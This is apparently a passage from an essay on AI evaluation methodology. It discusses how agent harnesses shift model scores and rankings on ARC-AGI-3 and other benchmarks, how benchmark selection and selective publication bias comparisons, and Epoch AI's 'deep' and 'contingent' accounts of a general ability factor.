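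Other harnesses have also raised Claude's scores. *Kepler* (2026) cites three runs of Opus 5 with a coding harness that each scored about 95%. With Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, and an 11-line prompt, Claude reached 96.2% and Sol 73.7%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 on 25 games, though this is a vendor's report about its own product. If these results hold on the private games, ARC-AGI-3 hardly separates Astra from Opus 5 when both have good software, and much of the 25-point gap reflects how well each model performs without it.

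In Legg and Hutter's terms, a harness is part of the environment, as a rat's nose is, so two harnesses are two environments. Someone who buys a complete product may prefer to count the harness as part of the agent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model with several harnesses when evaluating the model itself, and treating the harness as part of the system when evaluating the whole system.

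Scores can change greatly without changing the ranking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which a change of harness lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Claude stayed 22 points ahead. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 research and development tasks with three harness arrangements. The models ranked in the same order with all three.

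In other experiments, the order did change. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a single benchmark. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, the harness substantially changes which models appear best on some benchmarks but not on others. *PRO-LONG* (2026) provides a small example from ARC-AGI-3. With the harness it introduces, Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.2%. But GPT-5.5 had already scored 45.1% with another harness, while 42.4% was the best public result for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 therefore leads slightly if both models use the new harness, and GPT-5.5 leads slightly if each uses its best one. These gaps of one to three points might not reappear if the test were repeated.

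The best harness also varies from task to task. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested six harnesses on three benchmarks. The best harness for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed with the benchmark, while Kimi did best with the same one on all three. A ranking of models that leaves out the harness can therefore average over differences that determine how well a model does on a particular task.

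### How people choose the tests

Estimating how often real environments reverse rankings would require a representative sample of those environments. Benchmarks don't provide one, because developers know which tests people care about and train their models to do well on them. Insa Cabrera complained in 2011 that designers were adjusting their algorithms to the evaluation tasks. Krakauer describes the modern version as a feedback loop in which labs optimise for known benchmarks and test designers respond to what models can already do, a loop that human intelligence testing doesn't have.

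If all the labs train for the same tests, successive models will improve on all those tests together. This strengthens the correlations between scores and makes reversals look rare, but the order of the models may be less stable on tasks that nobody trained for. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it helps with everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers improve each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

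The difference matters for a default ranking because a model's lead should carry over to an unexamined environment in the deep world, but only to environments similar to those its developer worked on in the contingent world. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. But in OpenAI's table, the more recent Claude Fable 5 scores 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, ahead of Sol's 83.0%. The improvement could come from more general ability or from more training in mathematics.

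Other kinds of selection may increase the number of reversals. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the top models do badly on them, and people lose interest in those that every model passes. The tests in use are therefore the ones that still separate the leading models. They may exaggerate how often those models' rankings would reverse in routine work, where several might do equally well.

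Selective publication can also bias the record. Suppose a model beats a rival on 60% of tests, and its developer publishes every win but only half of the losses. The model would then lead on 75% of the published tests. OpenAI's table does include several losses to Claude models, but OpenAI chose the tests and created some of them. Astra's wins over Sol on all 31 tests are therefore weaker evidence of dominance than wins on 31 tests picked by an outsider would be.

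Some environments are hard to turn into a benchmark. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A model playing them doesn't face rivals that react to its reputation or many copies of itself competing for the same resource. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026), a preprint, argues that the problem grows as minds become less alike. Its framework gives only a partial order of agents, so it may leave some pairs unranked. It also implies that an evaluator can judge another system reliably only if the two share enough of their senses and ways of interpreting what they observe.

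Epoch AI proposes a more practical check, which is to test models on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that none of them has trained on, and see whether the results follow the general component. If they did, the case for the deep world would be stronger. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't easily tell which tasks count as unusual.
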